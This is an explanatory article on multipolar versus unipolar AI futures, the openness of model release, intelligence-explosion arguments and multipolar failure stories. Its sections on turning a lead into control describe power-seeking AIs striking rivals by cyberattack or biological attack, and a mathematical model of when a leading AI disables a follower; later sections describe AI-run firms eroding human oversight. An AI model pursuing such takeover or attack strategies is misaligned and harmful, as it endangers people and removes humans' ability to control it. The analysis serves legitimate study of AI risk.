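# Multipolar scenarios for advanced AI and the role of openness in research and model release

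## What multipolar and open mean in AI

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) here means systems that match or exceed people at nearly all intellectual work. In a multipolar scenario, several actors or AI systems have comparable power and none can impose its will on the rest. In a unipolar scenario, one actor or AI system is far more powerful than all others. Which of these futures arrives may depend in part on how much AI developers share. Some publish their methods and let anyone download their models, while others sell access to a service and keep their methods and models private. People who study AI disagree over whether several comparable developers would be safer than a single leader, and over whether sharing makes AI safer or mainly spreads its dangers.

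### One centre of power or several

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) used the term "singleton" for the extreme case of central power, a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controls the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a superintelligent machine that no one could thwart, but Bostrom's examples also include a democratic world republic and a moral code that enough people enforced on one another.

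A singleton therefore need not mean rule by a few. Suppose every state signed a treaty giving one organisation final authority over weapons, advanced AI and the use of force, with inspectors and the power to stop any member that cheated or tried to leave. The members could vote on its rules, and nearly two hundred governments could go on pursuing their own ends under it, but it would still be a singleton because nobody could override it. The United Nations is not a singleton, since any permanent member of the Security Council can veto action against itself. The concept interests Bostrom because any singleton, good or bad, could solve global coordination problems such as arms races. The danger, in his account, is that a bad one would have no rivals to overtake it or take in its emigrants.

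A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world. The holder could then form a singleton by keeping everyone else from catching up, though a singleton could also form by treaty, without such a lead. A unipolar world can fall well short of a singleton. For example, a company might be years ahead of every competitor in AI and still answer to a government that can shut off its data centres.

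How many poles a world has depends on what one counts. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, a score of 55 on its general index, as the programmer Simon Willison reported. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 53. That frontier (the most capable AI models at a given time, and the developers who make them) had four poles if one counts developers but two if one counts states, because the other three companies are American. Test scores are only a rough guide to power, which also depends on chips, money and what governments will do for their own firms.

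Counting AI systems gives yet another answer. Ten firms may deploy copies of one model, so that customers can choose among ten suppliers but all ten products share any hidden flaw in it. Conversely, one firm may run many AIs with different designs and goals. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), suggests that if a variety of AIs did help to keep each of them in check, a single developer might be better placed than many rivals to keep them evenly matched. Anyone arguing for or against a multipolar world therefore has to say whether they mean developers, states or AI systems.

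Bostrom judges openness by its effect on two problems, which can also be used to assess how power is spread. The control problem is how to make advanced AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get those who control advanced AI to use it for the common good. Solving one does not solve the other. An AI that faithfully carries out a tyrant's orders is under control but is not used for the common good, and a well-meaning public laboratory could still build an AI that pursues a goal nobody gave it.

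### Openness as a set of dials

Bostrom describes openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions", meaning that a developer can choose how open to be on each one separately. An organisation can share its scientific methods and results, the code that trains and runs its models, its training data, and its safety methods. It can tell outsiders what its newest systems can do and what the organisation's goals are. It can also open up its governance by letting outsiders supervise its decisions. At the most open extreme, Bostrom imagines webcams running in the laboratory and strangers taking part in management meetings.

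His 2017 list had no separate entry for weights, which have since become central to the debate. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and change the model. They matter so much because training is the most expensive step. It costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the result for free.

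Research openness, by contrast, means publishing methods, code, results, safety findings or plans, whether or not the developer releases weights. Developers often do one without the other. A company can publish all its safety research but no weights, or release weights without disclosing the training data. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy because the benefits and risks depend on which combination of parts a developer makes public. Irene Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorts the parts by what outsiders can do with them. Training data and test results help outsiders analyse a model's risks, while training code and settings help them build a similar model.

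### From internal use to open source

Solaiman set out six levels of access to a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar scale with seven levels. Together they give the following range.

| Level of release | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing; they may not even know the model exists | Gopher (DeepMind) |
| Restricted access | Try the model, if the developer has selected them | Larger versions of GPT-2 in May 2019 (OpenAI) |
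| Hosted service | Use the model through an app or website | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| Programming interface, or API | Send requests from their own software, usually for a fee | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API with fine-tuning | Also train the model further on their own examples, on the developer's machines | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download, run and change the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
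| Weights, data and code with limits on use | Also study or repeat the training, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Full open source | All of this without limits on use | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights, and others can use the model only through the developer's service, if at all. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but usually not its training data or full training code. Companies and journalists often call such models "open source", which overstates how much the developer has shared. Meta's Llama models, for instance, came with restrictive licences and without training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of the sixteen notable open releases checked in August 2026 included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Specialists also disagree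 about which models count as fully open. Solaiman includes BLOOM, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it one step lower because of limits on its use.

A developer can easily move a model towards the open end of this range, but cannot easily move it back. The provider of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, monitor for abuse and cut off accounts. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of this for copies that other people hold. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual misusers, but anyone who kept a copy can post it elsewhere. The developer can release a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Licences are a weak substitute for these controls. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adapted Meta's models although the licence explicitly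 forbade it.

A model's size used to offer some protection. In 2023 Solaiman thought ordinary consumer hardware was unlikely to support large and powerful models. But according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), a model with 816 billion parameters, or weights, could run on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory. A small office can buy that equipment, though it is still expensive.

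Closed weights can also be leaked or stolen. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model first and release the weights later, but someone leaked them after twelve days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025, but says it is doubtful that AI data centres could withstand the best-equipped attackers. A rival can also reproduce some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training another model on the first model's outputs.

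Because a release of weights can't be undone, the developer has to judge its dangers beforehand, including those that might emerge later when others fine-tune the model. Many assessments are based on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. This test is sensible for a single release but can mislead over a series, since each release raises the baseline for the next and many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

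### Release practice since 2015

OpenAI's founders put openness into its name. In its December announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit that wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It promised to share any patents with the world and to encourage its researchers to publish. Elon Musk, one of its two chairs, made a case at the time for both openness and a multipolar world, arguing that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible so that no small group would have such power alone.

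OpenAI began to retreat from openness within three years. In its 2018 Charter, it said it still published most of its AI research, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this and sharing safety research to become more important. Willison compared versions of OpenAI's mission statement and found that it deleted a sentence that same year about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way".

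GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs. In February 2019 OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model, its dataset and its training code because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It explained the decision in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI conceded there that some other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped mainly to gain time for discussion. In May it released a version with 345 million parameters and gave larger ones to selected partners. It released the full weights on 5 November.

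During those nine months, OpenAI's partners tested GPT-2. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune it to produce propaganda. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of its text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. OpenAI treated this small difference as a reason to release the full model, an early form of marginal-risk reasoning. It had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but this was weak evidence about the full model, which the public did not yet have. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

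Solaiman's survey of releases up to 2022 found that limited access became more common after GPT-2, especially for large companies' more powerful language models, while models with fewer than six billion parameters generally remained relatively open. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 only through an API, and it released no further open-weight language models until gpt-oss in August 2025.

Meta took the opposite course with its Llama models, which it began to release in early 2023. Llama 4 received mixed reviews in 2025, as VentureBeat recounts, and the company reorganised its AI work. Its next model, Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was closed. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) noted the change of strategy. Six months later, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open under a licence with limited commercial terms. Other American companies have their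 own reasons to release weights. Nvidia is expanding its Nemotron family because it hopes that models customers can adapt will help it sell more chips, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

By then Chinese developers led in open weights. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on a number of tests. Alibaba's Qwen family overtook Llama in total downloads that September, and by March 2026 it had reached 942.1 million against Llama's 476.0 million, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026). Downloads are a crude measure, and DeepSeek was ahead of Qwen among the very largest models, but other counts also show Chinese developers leading. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use in scientific papers that relied on a single model family. On OpenRouter,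 a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Mozilla found that eight of the ten busiest models in August 2026 had open weights and that Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. That finding covers only the traffic customers send through OpenRouter, not the whole market. The lag between a closed model reaching a score and the first open-weight model matching it was by now a matter of months.

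### How openness may multiply rivals

Openness affects the number of poles because it makes developers' resources more equal. Bostrom reasons that if developers all know the same algorithms and can use the same code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can work close to the frontier. Open weights go further, since recipients don't have to train the model themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that open-weight models distribute power and reduce single points of failure, but are fundamentally hard to safeguard. Releasing a model's weights may therefore make power less concentrated while making misuse harder to prevent.

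Openness can create more near-equal rivals, but this depends on who shares. The leading developer narrows its own lead when it publishes its methods or weights, whereas publication by the fifth-place developer helps those behind it catch up but leaves the leader's position unchanged. A popular open-weight model may also produce a thousand new businesses without adding any independent AI systems, if they all run the same weights.

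## Arguments about whether one developer would pull ahead

A world with several comparable AI developers could become unipolar by at least three routes. One developer's AI could speed up its own improvement until rivals could no longer catch up. Companies could merge, or a government could take them over and run them as one project. States could also agree to put advanced AI under a single authority. Most of the debate is about self-improvement, since a developer could pull ahead that way without anyone else's consent.

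### The feedback argument

AI research is intellectual work, so AI may come to do it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, describe the feedback loop that could result. AI systems that are good at research enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. They call this an intelligence explosion if the cycle compresses years of progress into months or less. The paper concentrates on software. A developer can put a better model to work almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

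Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, the chips one leading developer already has could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Once research is fully automated, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply this AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the US took seven decades to grow that much. Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. In November, the evaluator METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had up to October 2025.

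More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which is an easy gain but can only be made once. Economists summarise the balance between added effort and harder ideas in a number called the returns to research effort, or r. Roughly, r is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software means a larger workforce. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles the workforce, and progress speeds up. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate, and if r is below 1, it slows.

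Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r stayed at these levels and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But the estimates rest on limited historical data. An explosion could also start and then stall if r fell as researchers used up the easier ideas.

Tasks that only humans can do might also hold up the cycle. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, growth keeps accelerating only if

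λ × min(η, μ/(1 − σ)) > β.

Here η is how fast effective computing power grows as the technology improves, and μ/(1 − σ) is how fast human-only tasks become less of a limit on research as their share shrinks. The factor λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's efforts, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Only the smaller of η and μ/(1 − σ) matters, because the slower process limits the pace of research. A developer with extremely efficient models could therefore still see no explosion if the share of tasks that need humans shrank too slowly.

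### Two developers three months apart

Even if an intelligence explosion happens, rivals may go through one too. For example, two developers might follow the same path, with one three months behind the other. If capability is the size of each developer's AI research workforce, in thousands of expert equivalents, the leader might have 100 when the follower has 50. With steady progress, each adds 50 every three months. With exponential growth, each doubles its workforce every three months. With accelerating growth, the growth rate rises with capability, so the leader triples its workforce in the next three months, quadruples it in the three months after that, and then multiplies it by five.

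| Month | Steady progress (leader / follower) | Exponential growth (leader / follower) | Accelerating growth (leader / follower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 50 | 100 / 50 | 100 / 50 |
| 3 | 150 / 100 | 200 / 100 | 300 / 100 |
| 6 | 200 / 150 | 400 / 200 | 1,200 / 300 |
| 9 | 250 / 200 | 800 / 400 | 6,000 / 1,200 |

In every column the follower reaches the leader's level exactly three months later. With steady progress the gap stays at 50, which matters less and less as both grow. With exponential growth the gap widens from 50 to 400, but the leader remains twice as capable as the follower. The ratio widens only with accelerating growth, which happens when r is above 1, and it then goes from two to five. Accelerating growth is the basis of what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the dominance doctrine, the view that even a small lead at the right moment becomes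 insurmountable.

The example assumes that the lead in time stays fixed, but it may change. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a developer could build up a dangerous lead even without a sudden jump in AI progress. He thought that a country thirty years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough. A developer could gain that lead by using everyone else's public discoveries without publishing its own.

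Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he compares the developers to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway. The distance between them grows, but a car that set off three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the leader's head start in time shrinks sharply as everyone speeds up. Kokotajlo concluded that the more widely progress is spread, the harder it is for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start might keep one.

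Whether one developer pulls ahead depends a great deal on secrecy. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models closed laboratories as concentrating the gains from self-improvement inside each organisation, and exchange as spreading them across a network, though its parameters are only illustrative.

### Why the feedback may be too slow

The AI researcher Beren Millidge gives the fullest case for expecting several powers in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026). He uses "monotheism" for a world run by a singleton and "polytheism" for one with many AIs of roughly equal power, whether a handful or a vast population. His main condition for an AI to become a singleton is that the time it takes to double its capability must be much shorter than its lead. With a three-month lead, an AI that doubled every week could double thirteen times and become about 8,000 times as capable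 before its nearest rival got started, while one that doubled every six months would not complete a single doubling.

Early writers on the subject imagined doubling times of seconds or hours, because they assumed that AI would think at the speed of a computer processor. Today's models are millions of times slower, and training a successor commonly takes three to six months. If every round of improvement needs a new training run, a developer three months ahead gets one round at most before its rivals begin theirs. Millidge accepts that this argument may depend too much on how AI companies work today. An AI might improve much faster by learning new skills without retraining, or by rewriting the software around its model.

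He also suspects that returns to intelligence are diminishing. Developers have to keep doubling training resources to get the same reduction in a model's errors each time. Algorithms seem to improve by a roughly constant percentage each year even though the field is growing rapidly, which suggests that each researcher achieves less. He cites Moore's law as evidence against diminishing returns, because he believes computing power grew exponentially for a long time without exponential growth in investment or staff. That example is doubtful, since Chan and colleagues list computer hardware among the fields where steady progress has taken substantially more research labour.

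Millidge's pessimism about returns can be consistent with estimates of r above 1 because the two rest on different measurements. His point about training concerns how a model's performance responds to resources, whereas r concerns how research effort improves efficiency, so r can exceed 1 even while improving performance takes more and more resources. The estimates of r bear more directly on the feedback argument, but they come from a period when humans did nearly all the research.

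Shortages of chips and energy may be harder to overcome, because a developer can only add either over months and years. How much a chip shortage slows progress depends on whether researchers can make up for the missing computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studied four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. In its main model, researchers and computing power were strong substitutes, so a growing AI workforce could sustain progress on a fixed stock of chips. But chips could still limit progress if researchers can only test ideas in experiments as large as frontier training runs. Nobody has yet shown how far results from small experiments apply to the largest models.

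All these limits matter more when competition is close, because the leader has less time. Millidge observes that belief in a single winner was more common when OpenAI was years ahead than it is now that several companies are close together. He adds that this closeness is not evidence against a single winner, because people who expect one also expect a race beforehand. If he is right about timing, a developer that cannot win can still benefit from racing, because staying close behind reduces the winner's chance of taking over.

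### Turning a lead into control

A lead in capability becomes a decisive strategic advantage only if the leader can convert it into physical or political power before others catch up or respond. Millidge thinks the quickest way would be a cyberattack that deletes rivals' models or plants faults that slowly degrade them. A biological attack on rivals' staff might take weeks to months. Winning political influence, or earning enough money to buy up the world's chips, would probably take longer than the few months a leader would have in a close race.

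Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a decisive advantage may need a very large lead. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI that matches the best humans at all intellectual work.) On an imagined scale of capability, an AI at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals one level behind. Military strength also depends largely on having many weapons, such as drones, which a leader must still manufacture. Meanwhile, rivals can steal the leader's weights or distil its models. They report that people generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level would keep out a well-resourced state. A desperate state could also sabotage or bomb data centres.

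They also argue that the faster AI improves during an intelligence explosion, the more likely a developer hoping to gain from it is to lose control of the AI. The world might still become unipolar, but with the AI in charge instead of the company or country that built it.

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein turn the contest between leader and follower into a mathematical model. They call the question of how likely a unipolar outcome is "the polarity problem". In the simplest version of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model there are two power-seeking AIs. The leader tries to disable the follower for good, and the follower tries to prepare a defence in time. Both take equally long to develop to the point where they can act, so that period cancels out. The leader wins if

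attack time < lag time + defence time.

If two developers are again three months (90 days) apart and an attack takes 60 days to prepare, the leader strikes before the follower's AI can act at all. If an attack takes 150 days and a defence 40, the follower is ready after 130 days and survives. Slowing both attack and defence can also change the result. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example with an attack time of 100, a defence time of 50 and a lag of 51. The leader narrowly wins because its attack is ready at 100 and the follower's defence at 101. If scarce resources make both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack is ready at 150 and the defence at 126, so the follower survives.

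There is a tentative case that the odds favour the leader. An attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed, so attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. In one example, where rivals probably lag by months and attacks take days, the chance of a unipolar outcome is at least 92%. Heavier investment may favour defence, because a defender can eventually find and repair most flaws. Millidge thinks the balance in cybersecurity already generally favours defence, although he suspects that a superintelligence would be very good at attacking. Much of the disagreement about small leads is about this balance, which nobody can measure for AIs that don't yet exist.

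When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein extend the simple model to let the AIs weigh possible gains and losses, the leader almost always attacks unless failure would leave it much worse off. If neither AI knows which of them is ahead, both have more reason to defend, since an attack is less likely to succeed and the other AI might be ahead and strike first. Having more rivals also makes a takeover harder, because the leader must beat all of them and may need a separate attack for each if they are built differently. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume throughout that the AIs can't bargain, because the leader would have reason to break any deal. If trade were valuable enough for the leader to keep its deals, several powers would be more likely to survive.

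### Slow growth and coalitions

A leader might be able to use its larger resources to grow faster until nobody could resist it, without attacking anyone. Human organisations tend to run into trouble as they grow, because their members misunderstand one another and pursue their own ends. Millidge suspects that AIs would largely avoid this, partly because they could exchange information vastly faster than people can talk.

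Millidge expects coalitions to stop such a leader. He points out that weaker players in multiplayer strategy games see who is getting ahead and join forces. A leader that can beat any single rival may still lose to several together, so he predicts a fairly stable group of powerful AIs unless growth is extremely fast. In the worked example, two followers together could match the leader at month nine under exponential growth, but it would take five followers under accelerating growth. Millidge acknowledges that the analogy is loose, since players in games can communicate instantly and mostly care only about winning. Kokotajlo was less hopeful about coalitions because he thought AI research would be harder to share than goods. He also noted that a successful coalition could itself become the dominant project.

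The same question arises for national economies. The research organisation Forethought examines it in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If the United States and Britain grow at the same exponential rate, an American economy eight times larger stays eight times larger. But advanced AI might make output grow along the curve

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. On this curve a country's growth rate rises with its size, so the largest economy pulls away. Trade complicates matters because countries that trade with one another grow as one bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could outgrow it. A country or alliance would need more than half, which the United States and its allies together already have.

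Forethought considers the spread of technology a more serious obstacle. American AI companies would earn most by selling their services abroad, for instance by directing workers and machines in German factories. That would put the new robots in Germany, where others could copy them. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

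A leading developer may be able to pull ahead without self-improving AI. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated two competing economies under thousands of different assumptions. In some cases the follower caught up, while in others a modest lead grew into overwhelming dominance. A lead could compound because using AI widely produced data for improving it, or because profits paid for more hardware. Followers did much better if they responded early. Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that its owners can control it, so the results show what could happen under those conditions but not how likely it is.

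### One project by merger or treaty

A government could also create a single leader by combining its country's AI companies. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. In 2026 President Donald Trump said that the government might take stakes in AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI And xAI* (2026). Ackerman goes further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), while the R Street Institute opposes any government control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Public ownership would not necessarily produce a single developer, because the government could own all or part of several companies and let them keep competing.

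Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging all Western AGI development into one project. Pooling the West's chips might speed up the project's work and lengthen its lead over China, which could let it pause at the most dangerous stage, when AI is passing from human level to far beyond it. Western companies would no longer be competing with each other, so they would have less reason to neglect safety. A single project would also have fewer separate security systems to protect, and could draw on the government's best protection against spies.

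Each of these benefits is uncertain. China might merge its own projects in response, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the United States down by blockading Taiwan. Leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it politically hard to pause. The project could suffer from bureaucracy and lose the innovation that comes from competition. It would be a more valuable target for spies, and a very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. Rivalry between companies can also improve safety if they examine each other's systems or compete for customers who want safe products.

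Forethought thinks a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but it has little confidence in this view. It might change its mind if the government could secure one project but not several, if regulation failed to restrain competition between Western companies, or if China lacked the chips to respond. The case for merging is therefore strongest for someone who fears theft and reckless competition more than abuse of power by the merged project.

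Some supporters of merging AGI projects say a single project will emerge anyway, because training costs will drive out all but one developer. Forethought replies that rising costs suggest fewer projects, but not necessarily only one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two developers could split the revenue and both still cover their costs. Competition law also discourages monopolies, and a government can work with several companies through contracts. To stop any company from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, the government could require the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model, so that they never fall too far behind.

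Governments could also agree to develop AGI together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this option. Such an agreement would need reliable ways to check that nobody was running a secret project, and Chan and colleagues call for more research on how to do this. A country confident of its lead would have the least reason to sign, while uncertainty about who was ahead could make an agreement more attractive to everyone. Millidge suggests that rival AIs might eventually make a deal of their own, dividing resources according to their relative power. A body strong enough to enforce that deal on all of them would be a singleton.

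## Arguments about safety and power in a world of several advanced AIs

Several AI developers might keep roughly equal power, with none pulling ahead. Opponents of such a world argue that more actors would mean more chances of disaster, and that competition would push people to hand their decisions to machines. Supporters answer that nobody could then seize control of the future for themselves, and that rivals would catch one another's mistakes. Measurement can't settle these arguments because nobody has observed a world of several advanced AIs, and many of the premises concern technologies and AIs that don't exist yet.

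### More actors, more chances of disaster

The simplest argument against a multipolar world is that destructive technology could become available to too many people. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. No government could have kept the secret for long or removed those materials from daily life, and a small number of extortionists and nihilists could have destroyed many cities. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce.

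A future invention might be both highly destructive and easy to use. Bostrom calls the present world order "semi-anarchic" because states can't reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, no authority reliably solves global coordination problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He argues that under these conditions, devastation would be extremely likely if a technology gave attackers a large enough advantage over defenders. He leaves open whether such a technology exists. The general remedies he considers are much more effective policing and stronger global governance, and stronger global governance moves the world towards a single centre of power.

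The danger grows with the number of actors who hold the technology. If each of n actors has a probability p of using it in a given year, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 1%, an arbitrary figure, the results are as follows.

| Independent actors | Chance of use within one year | Chance of use within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
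| 3 | 3.0% | 26.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 99.3% |

Real actors would not be independent. If all of them would use the technology only in the same crisis, the chance stays at 1% a year however many there are, though they might then all use it at once. Uncertainty about p can also lower the chance. If p is equally likely to be zero or 2% for everyone, the one-year chance for fifty actors is 32%, not 39.5%. Latecomers, however, may be more reckless than the first to acquire the technology. With nine actors at 1% and a tenth at 10%, the chance is almost 18% a year. Fear of a rival might also make each actor quicker to strike, while fear of retaliation might hold them back, as many people believe it has with nuclear weapons.

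The economist Robin Hanson objected to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis in a 2018 post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He said nobody had shown him data in which small groups become more destructive over time. He quoted Anders Sandberg, who found that AK-47 rifles and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons needed large support teams. This is weak evidence about a technology nobody has invented yet. Hanson's other objection, that strong governance has extreme dangers of its own, is harder to answer, and Bostrom's paper barely discusses those dangers. A world government with constant surveillance might prevent a homemade bomb but become a tyranny that nobody could remove.

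The calculation also includes everyone who can use the technology, who may far outnumber its developers. Three AI companies that gave the public a capable assistant for designing bioweapons would create far more risk than fifty that kept theirs private. Openness matters most to this part of the argument because everyone who downloads a model's weights becomes a possible user of its dangerous abilities. Some risks may have narrower solutions than world government. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored firms could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine. Several independent powers could adopt that rule if they all agreed to it.

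### Making defence easier

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to reduce the advantage of attack without concentrating power. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic and "acc" for acceleration. Societies would speed up the development of technologies that help people protect themselves, such as air filtering against pandemics and software that can be mathematically proven secure. He thinks places that are easy to defend tend to support freer and less centralised societies, and gives mountainous Switzerland as an example.

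Even imperfect defences could greatly reduce the risk. If they stopped nine attacks in ten, the chance of a successful attack in the example above would fall to 1.0% a year with ten actors and 4.9% with fifty, so the risk with fifty actors would be lower than it was with ten and no defences.

But some weapons may have no affordable defence, and Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons could be among them. Timing also favours attackers, who can use a new weapon as soon as it works, while a defender may have to refit every building in a city or update every computer in a hospital. Buterin's supporters can reply that AI would also help defenders work faster, and that a policy which protects against most threats is still worth having. Buterin's proposal therefore weakens the argument from attack and defence but doesn't refute it, because a single undefended route to mass destruction would be enough for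 Bostrom's conclusion. The proposal also helps less when the danger comes from ordinary business rather than an attacker.

### Losing control without a rebellion

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or AI is the cause. In one, technology companies sell software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software works so well that it starts to replace the managers, and companies that keep humans in charge fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction and manufacturing then begin to trade mainly with each other, too fast for banks and regulators to follow. Critch calls this network the "production web".

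For a long time people are delighted, because the web sells them goods at very low prices. The low prices also make it hard to prove in court that anyone has been harmed. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and supply people's basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines don't.

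Critch then changes the details so that engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or the banks automate and keep up, and the ending is the same. He calls such a pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, one that continues whichever actors carry out its steps. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others carry on and that person catches up. In the production web, competition to produce more keeps the process going. Making one company's AI safe, or shutting it down, would not help much because a competitor would take its place.

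An obvious objection is that the companies' owners need oxygen too, so an AI that really served its shareholders would warn them about the shrinking supply and try to protect it. The story then seems to describe an ordinary failure to solve the control problem, repeated at each company. Critch replied in the discussion of his post that control can erode gradually. A board that is losing ground to competitors might tell its automated chief executive to consult it less often, even after the AI had warned that its decisions would drift from what the board wanted. Every board might prefer that they all slow down, but that would require an agreement. This reply makes the scenario more believable, but it doesn't show that the people running companies and governments would keep failing to agree as the danger to their own lives became obvious.

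*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to whole societies. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need them. For over a century, about 60% of American output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending is around 70% of output. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did most of this work, the economy and the state could continue without serving people well. The paper compares this to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

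Kulveit and colleagues argue that when the state tries to correct the economy, or the public tries to correct the state, the problem can move elsewhere. For example, a government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on their taxes, which would give it more power over them. Companies could meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have little say in what happens. In the worst outcome, they can't afford land, energy or food because AIs use them more profitably.

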